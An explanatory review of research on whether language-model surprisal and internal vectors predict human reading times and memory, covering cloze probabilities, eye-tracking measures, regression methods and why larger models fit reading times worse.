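# Do language models predict human memory and reading behaviour, and what would a psychology of machines require?

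## What is being predicted, and how does a language model supply the prediction?

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people understand, produce and remember language. Much of its evidence consists of times and errors, such as how many milliseconds a reader spends on a word or which sentences someone later mistakes for new ones. Over the past decade, psycholinguists have increasingly used language models to predict these data. A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words so far. Widely used chatbots run on such models, but most research on reading uses small, older ones whose probabilities anyone can inspect. The predictions are often good, but most of the dispute is about whether that makes a language model a model of the human mind.

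Take a sentence that Chung and Federmeier (2026), in *Prioritizing meaning*, gave to their participants: "His boss refused to give him a ...". Some people read the ending "raise", others "break". Both make sense, but hardly anyone would guess the second. Suppose that a language model gives "raise" a probability of 1/2 in this context and "break" a probability of 1/64 (round numbers, chosen for the arithmetic). The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

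surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. "Raise" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "break" has a surprisal of 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. Every halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word that the context makes certain has a surprisal of zero. Probabilities of successive words multiply, so their surprisals add. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) describes surprisal theory as tying the effort of processing a word to its surprisal.

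Because surprisal is logarithmic, halving a word's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 adds as much surprisal as halving it from 1/2 to 1/4. A good estimate of surprisal therefore needs accurate probabilities even for words that almost never occur in a given place.

### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model is trained on a very large body of text. It receives a stretch of that text and outputs the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody supplies rules of grammar. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 learned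 from as many as 15 trillion.

The context window is the preceding text that a model can use at once, which may be tens of thousands or even millions of words long. Most current models are Transformers, a type of neural network that uses attention to process this context. For each word, the network builds a vector (a list of numbers) from a weighted average of the vectors for earlier words, and the weights determine how much each earlier word counts. After "The keys to the cabinet", a heavy weight on "keys" would favour "are" over "is". Unlike human memories, the text in the window does not fade with time.

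A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that psycholinguists still use heavily, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". The probability of a split word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, point out that if a model builds "carpet" from "car" and "pet", then "car" can never come out less probable than "carpet", unless the analyst also counts the probability that the word ends after "car". Kiegeland and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their unit on scientific grounds and convert the model's probabilities to fit it, because changing the unit changes which reading times and controls enter the analysis.

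### Guesses and counts

Psychologists have measured predictability with the cloze task since 1953. People see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word, and a word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. Nair and Oh use sentences in which "she has to wear glasses in class" follows one of three openings: "Her vision is terrible and", "She looks very different when" or "Her mother was adamant that". Across 216 such triplets, people produced the target word about 91%, 20% and 1% of the time, or roughly 0.1, 2.3 and 6.6 bits.

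The method cannot measure low probabilities precisely enough to calculate surprisal for improbable words. With 90 responses per sentence, the smallest probability above zero is 1/90, and a word that nobody gave has a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Nair and Oh therefore add one to each word's count and a constant to the total. With 90 responses and a constant of 200, every word that nobody produced gets a probability of 1/290, or a surprisal of 8.2 bits, whether it is uncommon or bizarre. Oh and Linzen estimate that telling two improbable words apart would take many millions of participants. The task also collects a single, unhurried answer from each person, which may not come from the same processes as the fast, graded expectations people form while reading.

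An n-gram model uses counts from a body of text instead of people. To estimate the probability of "banana" after "I purchased a", it divides the number of times "I purchased a banana" occurs by the number of times "I purchased a" occurs. Two occurrences in a thousand would give 1/500, or about 9 bits. Many acceptable sequences never occur in the text, so the model usually falls back on a shorter sequence. Its limited context is harder to fix. N-gram models typically use only the previous one to four words, and in all three sentences about glasses, the four words before the target are "she has to wear". Such a model therefore assigns "glasses" the same probability in all three sentences and misses the effect of their openings.

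*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared these estimates on 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human responses. It used Pythia, an openly available family of language models in a range of sizes. The best model's ranking of the human answers correlated at 0.48 with how often people gave them. Counts of sequences up to five words long correlated at 0.18, and single-word frequency at practically zero. But the best model gave a probability of only about one in four to words that three in four people had produced. Pythia's probabilities also correlated at 0.48 with the five-word counts, about as strongly as the best model's did with the human answers.

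### What researchers record when people read

In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to reveal each word, and the reading time is the interval between presses. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* that the method is unnatural and combines several stages of processing into one number. Some of a word's difficulty also shows up only in the reading time for the next word, an effect called spillover.

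In eye-tracking studies, the whole sentence stays on the screen. The eyes rest on one point (a fixation), jump to another (a saccade), and sometimes jump backwards (a regression). For example, a reader might look at "glasses" for 210 milliseconds, shift slightly within the word and stay another 90, jump back to "wear" for 180, return to "glasses" for 150, and then move on. The standard measures count different parts of this record.

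| Measure | What it adds up | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 210 ms |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 300 ms |
| Go-past time | Everything from first landing on the word until the eyes pass it to the right, rereading included | 630 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, whenever they occur | 450 ms |

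A claim that surprisal "predicts reading times" is therefore incomplete until we know which reading time is meant. Gaze duration excludes the time spent looking back at "wear". When readers do look back, that time makes up much of go-past time. Readers also skip many short, common words, and some analyses, such as that of Kiegeland and colleagues, exclude words without a fixation.

### What researchers record when people remember

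In an old/new recognition test, people see items one at a time and judge whether they have seen each one before. In *Unexpected words that become your best memories*, Höltje, Bader and colleagues (2025) had German speakers read 200 sentences with expected or unexpected endings. Twelve minutes later, the participants took an unannounced test on the 200 endings, mixed with 250 words they had not read. An "old" response counts as a hit if the word was studied and a false alarm if it was new.

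The hit rate alone is worthless as a measure of memory, since a person who answers "old" every time scores 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", corrects for this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In a made-up example, a person answers "old" to 0.50 of the studied words and 0.13 of the new ones. The z of 0.50 is 0 and the z of 0.13 is −1.13, so d′ is about 1.13. Someone with an equally good memory who is more willing to say "old" might do so for 0.70 of the studied words and 0.27 of the new ones, which gives almost the same d′. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. Among the young adults Chung and Federmeier tested, d′ averaged 1.37 and ranged from 0.60 to 2.58.

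Memorability describes an item, while sensitivity describes a person. Researchers measure memorability by pooling many people's responses to the same word or sentence. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) use the average accuracy of those responses, from 0 to 1. *Zero-shot pseudowords memorability via representational content analysis* subtracts each word's false-alarm rate from its hit rate, using data from 234 people on 5,578 words.

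Free recall is harder because participants have to produce the material with no prompt. Chung and Federmeier asked people to type whatever they could remember, in any order, of the 16 sentences they had just read. Scorers accepted the gist, so "Police saw a man drunk" counted as recall of "The police had never seen a man so drunk", but "Someone was very drunk" did not. By this standard, people recalled about 28 of 96 sentences.

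### Four routes from a model to a prediction

The most direct method is to take the probabilities the model computes for each next word and convert them into surprisal. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, note that OpenAI removed much of that access for one of its models two days before their paper was accepted.

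Researchers can also use the vectors inside the network. They can use the distance between two sentences' vectors to measure how different their meanings are, and count a sentence as distinctive if it is far from most others. Or they can put all of the several hundred numbers in a word's vector into a statistical model that learns which of them track reading time.

Researchers can also ask the model for a prediction directly. Clark and colleagues told chat models that they were experts in psycholinguistics and asked for a memorability rating between 0 and 1, or a reading time in milliseconds for every word of a sentence. A judgement obtained this way, with no examples and no further training, is called a zero-shot rating. The last method is fine-tuning, in which the researcher trains the model further on part of the human data and has it predict the rest. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned their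 models on a quarter of each dataset.

These routes can give very different results. On self-paced reading times, Clark and colleagues found that prompted estimates explained 2 to 5% of the variation between words, while word length, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal together explained 8%. Fine-tuned models explained 15 to 21%, and a regression on the vectors of BERT, an older language model, did about as well. Fine-tuning did not always help. On gaze durations, one of OpenAI's models explained 57% of the variation after fine-tuning, but Gemma and Qwen did worse than with prompting alone.

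That comparison varies the model as well as the route. Hu and Levy kept the model fixed and compared the probabilities it gave "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", then asked it in a prompt which word was more likely to come next. Over a range of such tasks, the two methods often gave different results, more so the further the question was from next-word prediction. The direct probabilities usually did at least as well as the prompted answers. So a claim that a model predicts human memory, or fails to, means little unless we know which route was used.

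### Scoring the fit

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words take longer than common ones. Rare words also tend to have high surprisal, so a simple correlation between surprisal and reading time would include the effects of length and frequency. Researchers therefore fit two regressions, which are equations that predict each reading time from a weighted set of measurements. The first, the baseline, includes the word's length, its frequency and often its position in the sentence. To allow for spillover, analysts can also include the same properties of the preceding word. The second regression adds surprisal to the baseline.

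Each regression assigns a probability density to every possible reading time, and a better one puts more of it where the observed times fall. The logarithm of the density at the observed time is the log-likelihood. Predictive power is the average gain in that figure from baseline to fuller regression, preferably on data that neither has seen:

gain = average of [log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood of the baseline]

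The gains look tiny, and published charts show them in thousandths or ten-thousandths of a nat (the unit for natural logarithms) per observation. A gain of 0.001 nats makes each observed reading time about 0.1% more probable on average. Over tens of thousands of observations, that can be overwhelming evidence that surprisal helps predict reading times, even if it changes the prediction for any one word very little.

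R-squared instead measures the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than the average, and it can fall below 0 on new data. It is easier to grasp but also easier to misread, because a high R-squared may owe little to the language model. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which word length, word frequency and surprisal together reached an R-squared of 0.6 to 0.8 on gaze duration, but length and frequency explain more of reading time than surprisal does.

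The same method can compare two measures of predictability. Nair and Oh put cloze and GPT-2 surprisal into one regression and removed each in turn. On four of six reading measures, GPT-2 surprisal improved the fit when added to cloze, but not the reverse. When they recomputed GPT-2's probabilities from as many random samples per context as there had been human responses, this advantage disappeared. Part of the advantage therefore came from the finer resolution of GPT-2's probabilities rather than a closer resemblance to readers. Nair and Oh leave open the possibility that the model's probabilities fit human data for reasons unrelated to human-like prediction.

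A model's numbers could therefore match people's behaviour for two reasons. The model and people may reflect the same regularities in language, even if they work differently inside (shared statistics), or they may carry out relevantly similar processes (shared mechanism).

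## Does the predictability of a word account for how long people read it?

People read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones, and the difference is regular enough to state in milliseconds. The leading explanation is surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy derived from a more general idea in 2008. Hale took his probabilities from a grammar with weighted rules, as Kiegeland and colleagues recount. Researchers later began using language models because they give better estimates, but the theory doesn't depend on neural networks.

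### Why effort should grow with surprisal

Levy assumes that a reader keeps many interpretations of an unfinished sentence open, each with its own probability. After "His boss refused to give him a", some interpretations continue with "raise", some with "break" and some with other words. When the next word appears, the reader drops the interpretations that do not contain it and scales up the rest until their probabilities again add to one. Levy equates the effort of reading the word with the size of this revision.

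A standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each interpretation T, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

effort = Σ P(T | context, word) × log₂ [P(T | context, word) / P(T | context)]

Suppose again that "break" has a probability of 1/64. The interpretations that continue with "break" then have a combined probability of 1/64. Once the reader has seen the word, their combined probability is 1, and their relative proportions are unchanged. Each has become 64 times as probable, so every logarithm in the average is log₂ 64, or 6, and the effort is 6 bits, which is the surprisal of "break". For any word the factor is 1/P(word | context), so the divergence equals −log₂ P(word | context), regardless of how many interpretations there were or what they meant.

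This makes the theory easy to test, because researchers need only the probabilities of words and can ignore the interpretations. But the revision equals the surprisal only if each interpretation allows just one next word. If an interpretation is a meaning that several words could express, the revision is smaller than the surprisal. For example, the misprint "teh" for "the" is very improbable but hardly changes how readers interpret the sentence.

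A simpler account is that readers guess each word in advance, guess correctly as often as its probability implies, and lose a fixed amount of time when they are wrong. Average reading time would then fall in a straight line as probability rises. A word with a probability of 1/10,000 would take barely longer to read than one with a probability of 1/1,000, since readers would hardly ever guess either. On Levy's account, the drop from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 adds as much reading time as the drop from 1/10 to 1/100. The two accounts' predictions therefore differ most for improbable words, whose probabilities the cloze task measures least precisely.

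### Milliseconds per bit

Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, analysed the gaze durations of 10 people who had each read more than 50,000 words of British newspaper text, and the self-paced reading times of 35 American students on shorter passages. They used an n-gram model to estimate each word's probability, mainly from the two words before it. After controlling for word length and frequency, they fitted a curve without specifying its shape in advance. The relationship between surprisal and reading time was nearly linear, from almost certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million. Nine of the ten newspaper readers showed this pattern individually.

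The slope was 3.75 milliseconds per bit. "Break" has 5 bits more surprisal than "raise" in our example, so it should slow the reader by about 19 milliseconds (5 × 3.75). This is small compared with the average gaze duration, which *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports is generally under 250 milliseconds. In the eye-tracking data, the delay began on the word itself and extended to the next one. In self-paced reading, it began on the next word and lasted for two more, but the total delay was about the same.

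Smith and Levy also showed that a logarithmic curve can arise even if readers don't revise their interpretations. Suppose a reader processes "candy" in fragments, first "can-" and then "-dy", and takes longer on less predictable fragments. As with tokens, the fragments' probabilities multiply, while their reading times add up. Because logarithms turn products into sums, with enough fragments the total reading time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability, for almost any curve relating a fragment's probability to its reading time. So the straight line supports a family of theories, including Levy's. *What's surprising about surprisal* (Slaats and Martin, 2025) uses simulations to make the related point that surprisal fits human data well for reasons that can mislead anyone who bases a theory of mechanism on it alone.

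*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) supports the logarithmic curve, using six English datasets with more than 2.2 million observations. The researchers compared regressions that used raw probability, surprisal, or surprisal raised to various powers, and tested each on data not used to fit it. Raw probability did worse than every version of surprisal. Plain surprisal did best overall, and a curve free to take any shape did no better. Powers close to one did nearly as well, so the evidence against raw probability is much stronger than the evidence that reading time rises exactly linearly with surprisal. Estimates from two models larger than GPT-2 favoured a curve that bends upwards, but those models predicted reading times less well than GPT-2 did.

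The main evidence for a linear effect came from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. They wrote sentences for the experiment, measured predictability with the cloze task and found that self-paced reading times changed linearly with raw probability. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed those data with GPT-2's probabilities, the logarithmic curve fitted better. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, repeated the experiment with eye-tracking and did not reproduce the linear effect.

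### Other languages and other ways of reading

Most of this work used English. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) analysed the eye movements of 29 to 54 native speakers per language, who read translations of the same 12 encyclopaedia-style articles. Seven of the languages were Indo-European, and the others were Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Surprisal, calculated with probabilities from the multilingual language model mGPT, improved the prediction of gaze duration in every language. Gaze duration always increased by between 2 and 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, which would make "break" 10 to 20 milliseconds slower than "raise". Curves predicted the data no better than straight lines.

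Such agreement across languages with very different grammars is impressive, but Wilcox and colleagues gave skipped words a reading time of zero, which affects the size of the slope. Readers skip predictable words more often, so part of those 2 to 4 milliseconds may reflect whether people looked at a word at all. Smith and Levy left skipped words out of their eye-tracking analysis and still found the effect. Wilcox and colleagues also could not explain why surprisal predicted reading times relatively well in Italian but poorly in Spanish, a closely related language.

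Readers seem to slow down partly in anticipation of the next word. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) tested this with contextual entropy, which is the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy is high when the context leaves many continuations open, and it does not depend on which word then appears. Adding it to surprisal improved predictions of reading times, and sometimes entropy predicted them better than surprisal did. Wilcox and colleagues found a weaker effect across the languages they studied. Adding entropy to surprisal usually improved predictions, but replacing surprisal with entropy usually made them worse. Levy's argument covers only the revision after a word appears, so it does not explain this anticipatory slowing.

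The reader's purpose also matters. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used data from 360 people, half of whom saw a question before each paragraph. Everyone also read two of the articles twice. Surprisal still had a roughly linear effect when people were looking for an answer or rereading, but it predicted their reading times less well. The researchers then included the first reading in the model's context, to match the reader's situation. On the second pass, the model's surprisal fell almost to zero for every word and did not predict reading times, although people still slowed down on words that were improbable in the ordinary context.

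The theory is about the probabilities that readers themselves assign to words, and a language model's probabilities are only a substitute for these. A defender of the theory can therefore blame the rereading result on the model, and can do the same whenever a model's surprisal fails to fit reading times. This makes the theory hard to refute without an independent measure of what readers expect.

### Frequency or context?

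Common words tend to have low surprisal wherever they occur. To see how much of surprisal is really about context, suppose that "break" makes up one in every 4,096 words of English, another round number. Without any context its surprisal would be 12 bits. The sentence about the boss brings it down to 6, so the context has contributed 6 bits. This contribution is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and its context:

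surprisal = −log₂ P(word) − PMI

The first term is the word's frequency on a logarithmic scale. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction* that PMI and surprisal predict reading times equally well once frequency is in the regression. This follows from the equation, because either one can be calculated from the other and the frequency. But both correlate with frequency, so neither measures context alone.

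Opedal and colleagues removed from surprisal everything that word frequency could predict. The remainder explained much less of the variation in reading times than is usually credited to surprisal. They concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the role of context. The result held after a later correction to how they handled skipped words.

In a made-up example, frequency alone explains 6% of the variation in reading times, surprisal alone explains 7%, and the two together explain 8%. Surprisal therefore adds 2 points to what frequency explains, frequency adds 1 point to what surprisal explains, and the other 5 points are shared. Context would account for 2% of the variation by Opedal and colleagues' method, but 7% by a simple correlation. No further analysis of the same data can determine whether the shared 5 points are due to frequency or surprisal. People might read "the" quickly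 because they have seen it so often, or because it is likely in most contexts, which would make frequency itself a kind of expectation.

If a regression already includes frequency, adding surprisal also improves its fit by the same amount whether or not frequency has been removed from surprisal. Smith and Levy and Wilcox and colleagues reported improvements of this kind, so their results still hold. A cleaner test keeps the word the same and changes its context, so that length and frequency cannot explain a difference in reading time. Nair and Oh did this with three openings for "she has to wear glasses in class".

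Where context matters, much of its influence comes from nearby words. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) measured the effect of mGPT's surprisal on the total reading time of words in Spanish texts while limiting how much of the text the model received. When the model received the previous 20 words, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal was associated with an increase of 0.073 standard deviations in log reading time. With only three words, the increase was 0.050, so about two thirds of the effect remained with no more context than a good n-gram model uses.

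In Levy's account of surprisal theory, a word's probability is a "causal bottleneck", meaning that grammar, meaning and word frequency affect the reader's effort only by changing that probability. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) reported evidence against this, finding that probabilities based on the last few words helped to predict reading times even after the regression included surprisal from the whole context. Michaelov and Levy note that single-word frequency often does the same. These findings are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the theory, which requires the bottleneck, unless the models estimate these probabilities poorly. Shain and colleagues hold the weaker position that surprisal is one important cause of difficulty, and accept that it may not explain others, including garden-path sentences.

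### Predicting from the whole vector

Surprisal reduces everything a model has computed about a word to one number. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this discards information that helps predict reading times. mGPT processes text in 24 successive stages, called layers, each of which represents a word as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The researchers trained a separate regression on the vectors from each layer and compared it with surprisal. Their data came from English readers of Provo, a collection of texts, and readers of five languages from MECO, the collection that Wilcox and colleagues had used.

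The table shows how much each predictor reduced squared error, in squared milliseconds, compared with a regression that used only standard controls. In each cell, the first figure is for surprisal and the second is for the best of the 24 layers. Larger figures are better, and a negative figure means the predictor increased the error. Only figures in the same cell are directly comparable.

| Data | First fixation | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
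|---|---|---|---|
| English (Provo) | 2.3 / 17.9 | 40 / 57 | 291 / 198 |
| English (MECO) | 11.1 / 27.7 | 51 / 140 | 605 / 915 |
| Greek | 3.8 / 4.7 | 276 / 159 | 1,080 / 914 |
| Hebrew | 5.0 / 18.3 | 51 / 21 | 622 / 1,432 |
| Russian | 18.7 / 21.9 | 89 / 4 | 620 / 438 |
| Turkish | 2.6 / −3.7 | 187 / −14 | 1,643 / 973 |

The vectors predicted first fixations better than surprisal did in every sample except the Turkish one. For gaze duration, they did better only in English, while surprisal did better in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. Tsipidi and colleagues conclude that surprisal remains superior for total reading time, which is true of four of the six samples but not of Hebrew or the second English sample. Many of the differences are uncertain. For gaze duration, the vectors improved on the controls by a statistically significant margin only in the second English sample, and surprisal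 did so only in Greek, Russian and Turkish.

Picking the best of 24 layers favours the vectors, but the shortage of text works against them. The MECO articles contain at most about 3,000 words per language, and the regression has to find weights for 2,048 numbers. The poor results in Turkish and Russian may therefore mean that the regression had too little text to learn from, even if the vectors contain the right information.

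The layers that best predicted first fixations were mostly early ones. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that the order of the model's layers corresponds to the stages of human reading, with early layers matching the first moments on a word. Another possible explanation is that early layers stay close to the identity of the word, so a regression could use them to pick up which kinds of words attract longer looks, a finer-grained version of controlling for length and frequency. Comparing mGPT with an untrained network of the same design would help test this, because the untrained network would also give different words different vectors, but the researchers lacked the computing resources. They did scramble the reading times, which rules out some accidental fits but not this explanation.

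### The brain's response

Less predictable words also produce a larger N400, a negative shift in scalp voltage between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appears. Many researchers think it reflects the activation of the word's representations in the brain, so it might seem to measure the same effort as reading time.

Shain and colleagues discuss an earlier study of brain responses in which raw probability and surprisal each had a separate effect, as though highly predictable words were even easier to process than surprisal alone would suggest. They used GPT-2 to look for the same pattern in reading times. Raw probability helped explain reading times beyond surprisal in only two of their six datasets, and in the larger of those two the effect was reversed, with more probable words taking longer to read.

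Some effects of predictability also depend on preview, the glimpse readers normally get of a word before their eyes reach it. When experimenters replace that glimpse with a different word or random letters, predictability no longer affects first fixations or gaze durations, but it still affects go-past times and the N400. This suggests that the early eye-movement effects come from recognising a half-seen word rather than from revising an interpretation of the sentence. Shain and colleagues reply that predictability still has strong effects in self-paced reading, which offers no preview, and that a false preview may teach readers to rely less on their predictions.

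Michaelov and Levy also argue from timing. If readers look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds and need at least 110 to prepare the next eye movement, they must decide to move on within about 140 milliseconds of reaching the word. By then the word's own N400 has not begun, and the previous word's is still under way. Michaelov and Levy infer that first-pass reading time must often depend on shallow knowledge, such as which word came just before, because the reader has not yet fully interpreted the preceding words. Their argument relies on typical durations rather than a comparison of reading times and N400s in the same readers.

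Some of the disagreement may come from how laboratories record the N400. In a typical experiment, words appear one at a time and more slowly than people normally read, and readers can't preview the next word or look back. Word frequency and predictability have additive effects on eye movements. *Dissociating Word Frequency and Predictability Effects* (2015) raised the possibility that the N400 would show the same pattern if researchers recorded it during natural reading.

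## Why do stronger language models predict reading times less well?

Past a certain point, language models that are better at predicting the next word fit human reading times worse. This pattern is called inverse scaling of fit. Early studies found the opposite, as one would expect if reading time depends on how predictable a word is. In 2018 Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell compared n-gram models with recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a summary of it forward. They found that a model's ability to predict reading times rose linearly with its ability to predict the next word. Two years later Ethan Wilcox and others added Transformers and a network that builds grammatical trees, and found a similar trend. But these models were small by later standards, and the trend reversed when psycholinguists tested the much larger models that companies and research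 groups had released.

### Where the trend reverses

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 Transformers from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The human data came from two collections used throughout this research. Natural Stories contains the self-paced reading times of 181 people who read ten stories, and Dundee contains the eye movements of the ten newspaper readers whom Smith and Levy had studied. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best on both datasets, and each larger model did worse than the next smaller one.

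These models had also learned from far more text than the ones in the early studies, so the cause could have been size or training. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the two with eight Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers had saved copies during training. For most of the models, the fit to reading times improved until about two billion tokens and then declined. Large and small models did about equally well at two billion tokens, but by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse its fit.

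Oh and Schuler then trained eight smaller networks. Among the smallest of these, larger networks fitted reading times better, as in the early studies. The fit peaked at a network with two layers. When the researchers plotted fit against how well each network predicted the next word, networks of all sizes lay on a single curve that rose and then fell. The early studies had therefore covered the rising part of the curve, and the later studies the falling part.

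The figure of two billion tokens is uncertain because Oh and Schuler left word frequency out of the regressions that located the peak, and they accept that including it might move the peak. More training text also doesn't always make a model worse at predicting reading times. OPT models, trained on roughly 180 billion tokens, predicted both words and reading times better than GPT-2 models of the same size, which were trained on only 15 billion.

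The reversal has held up well in English. It appeared in an earlier analysis of GPT-2 that did control for word frequency. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared how well 30 models of up to 70 billion parameters predicted the gaze durations of their 360 readers, and the smallest model, Pythia-70m, predicted them best.

### The words behind the misfit

Oh and Schuler grouped words by part of speech and sentence structure, then compared the regressions' errors to find where the larger models predict reading times less well. Names contributed most to the decline in fit in both datasets and all three model families, and many of the other problem words were nouns and adjectives. The largest model's surprisal on these words was typically more than two bits below the smallest model's, so the regressions underestimated how long people took to read them.

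After "Elvis", for example, a large model predicts "Presley" with near certainty, but readers do not speed up to match. Oh and Schuler cite studies in which names took longer to process than common nouns such as "a singer", because names call up more associations. If so, a reader could be just as certain that "Presley" is coming and still linger on it, and a small model may fit the reading time for the wrong reason.

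The larger models also led to predicted reading times that were too long for some function words, such as "would" and "and". For example, a small model might give a surname 9 bits of surprisal and "would" 4 bits, while a large model gives them 6 and 3.5. Because the large model's surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit, say 5 instead of 4. The predicted delay for the surname falls from 36 to 30 milliseconds, which is too short, but the delay for "would" rises from 16 to 17.5. The large model's lower surprisal for names therefore distorts the predictions even for words to which both models give similar surprisals.

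### Do the models know too much?

Oh and Linzen argue that current models are "superhuman" predictors of the next word, partly because of what they retain from training. In their example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...", a reader who knows the answer will find "Tupelo" easy, but many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it. A large model has probably seen the fact many times in training, and can sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures. Oh and Linzen suspect that the same applies to idioms from many dialects and to famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models can recite but most people cannot.

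This explanation fits the errors on names. It also fits the decline during training, because models need a lot of text to learn rare facts. Oh and Linzen also cite an experiment that gave models extra training on specialised material such as biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved predictions of how experts read, but too much made the predictions worse. We would expect this if a model predicts a reader best when it knows about as much as the reader.

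A simpler possible explanation is that the models had memorised the test passages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that rules this out as the main cause, because stronger models still predicted reading times less well when their training text excluded those passages.

The amount of training text is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The best fit comes at two billion tokens, which is more than ten times as much language as a 12-year-old has encountered, so it does not come when model and reader have had equal experience of language. Networks may need more text than people to learn the same things, but then the size of the training set is a poor guide to how much a model knows. Oh and Linzen recommend training models on about as much text as a person encounters, such as the 100 million words of the BabyLM Challenge,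 a competition for learning from limited text, but they add that nobody yet knows whether this would remove the models' superhuman knowledge.

### Do the models remember the text too well?

Oh and Linzen's other explanation is that models remember the text they are processing better than people do. A character in a long Russian novel may return after hundreds of pages, when many readers have forgotten the name. A Transformer can retrieve the name exactly, as long as it is still in the context window.

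The clearest demonstration uses repeated passages. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) took five passages of roughly 50 to 100 words from spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. The 100 participants saw one word every 400 milliseconds. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had ten seconds to type the next word. GPT-2 Small made predictions for the same passages.

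When people and GPT-2 first saw one passage, their accuracy in predicting each word correlated at 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single showing. The participants knew that passages would repeat and had their wrong guesses corrected, so they had ample opportunity to memorise the words.

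Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's performance to induction heads. An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that work in parallel within a layer. For example, one passage mentions a "cool job washing dogs". When "washing" appears again, an induction head gives a large weight to the word that followed it last time, and the network predicts "dogs". This copying began abruptly in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers.

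The researchers then made the heads in one layer favour recent words. They tuned the strength of this recency bias to people's guesses on one passage and tested it on the other four. Adding the bias to the sixth layer raised the correlation with people by about 0.2 on repeated showings and lowered it by about 0.03 on first showings. It also increased surprisal on ordinary stories by about half a bit per word. The ninth layer gave a better compromise, with an increase of only about 0.2 bits. Oddly, the bias helped in every layer, including those before the copying starts, so induction heads may not fully explain the effect.

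Vaidya and colleagues measured guesses, but the rereading data of Gruteke Klein and colleagues show the same mismatch in eye movements. Surprisal fell to almost zero on the second reading in all 30 models, and it still did so when the smallest model was given the paragraphs that people had read in between.

These experiments show that Transformers and people remember text differently, but not that this difference causes inverse scaling. GPT-2 Small copied almost perfectly, yet it fits ordinary reading better than larger GPT-2 models do. Pythia-70m had the most predictive power of 30 models, yet its surprisal fell sharply on rereading. If the smallest models already remember too well, memory for exact words cannot by itself explain why larger ones do worse. It could still contribute if larger models use distant context more in ordinary text, which repeats names but not whole passages.

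### Do readers' eyes follow short-range statistics?

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times for ordinary text mainly reflect n-gram statistics, which language models learn first. Early in training, a model's predictions come closest to single-word frequencies, then to those of word pairs and triples, and later it learns longer and subtler patterns. If reading times depend mostly on the short patterns, a model should fit them best at that early stage and worse as it improves. This explanation does not require models to have superhuman ability. One reason to expect reading times to depend on short patterns is the timing argument that readers must often move their eyes off a word before they have fully interpreted the preceding ones.

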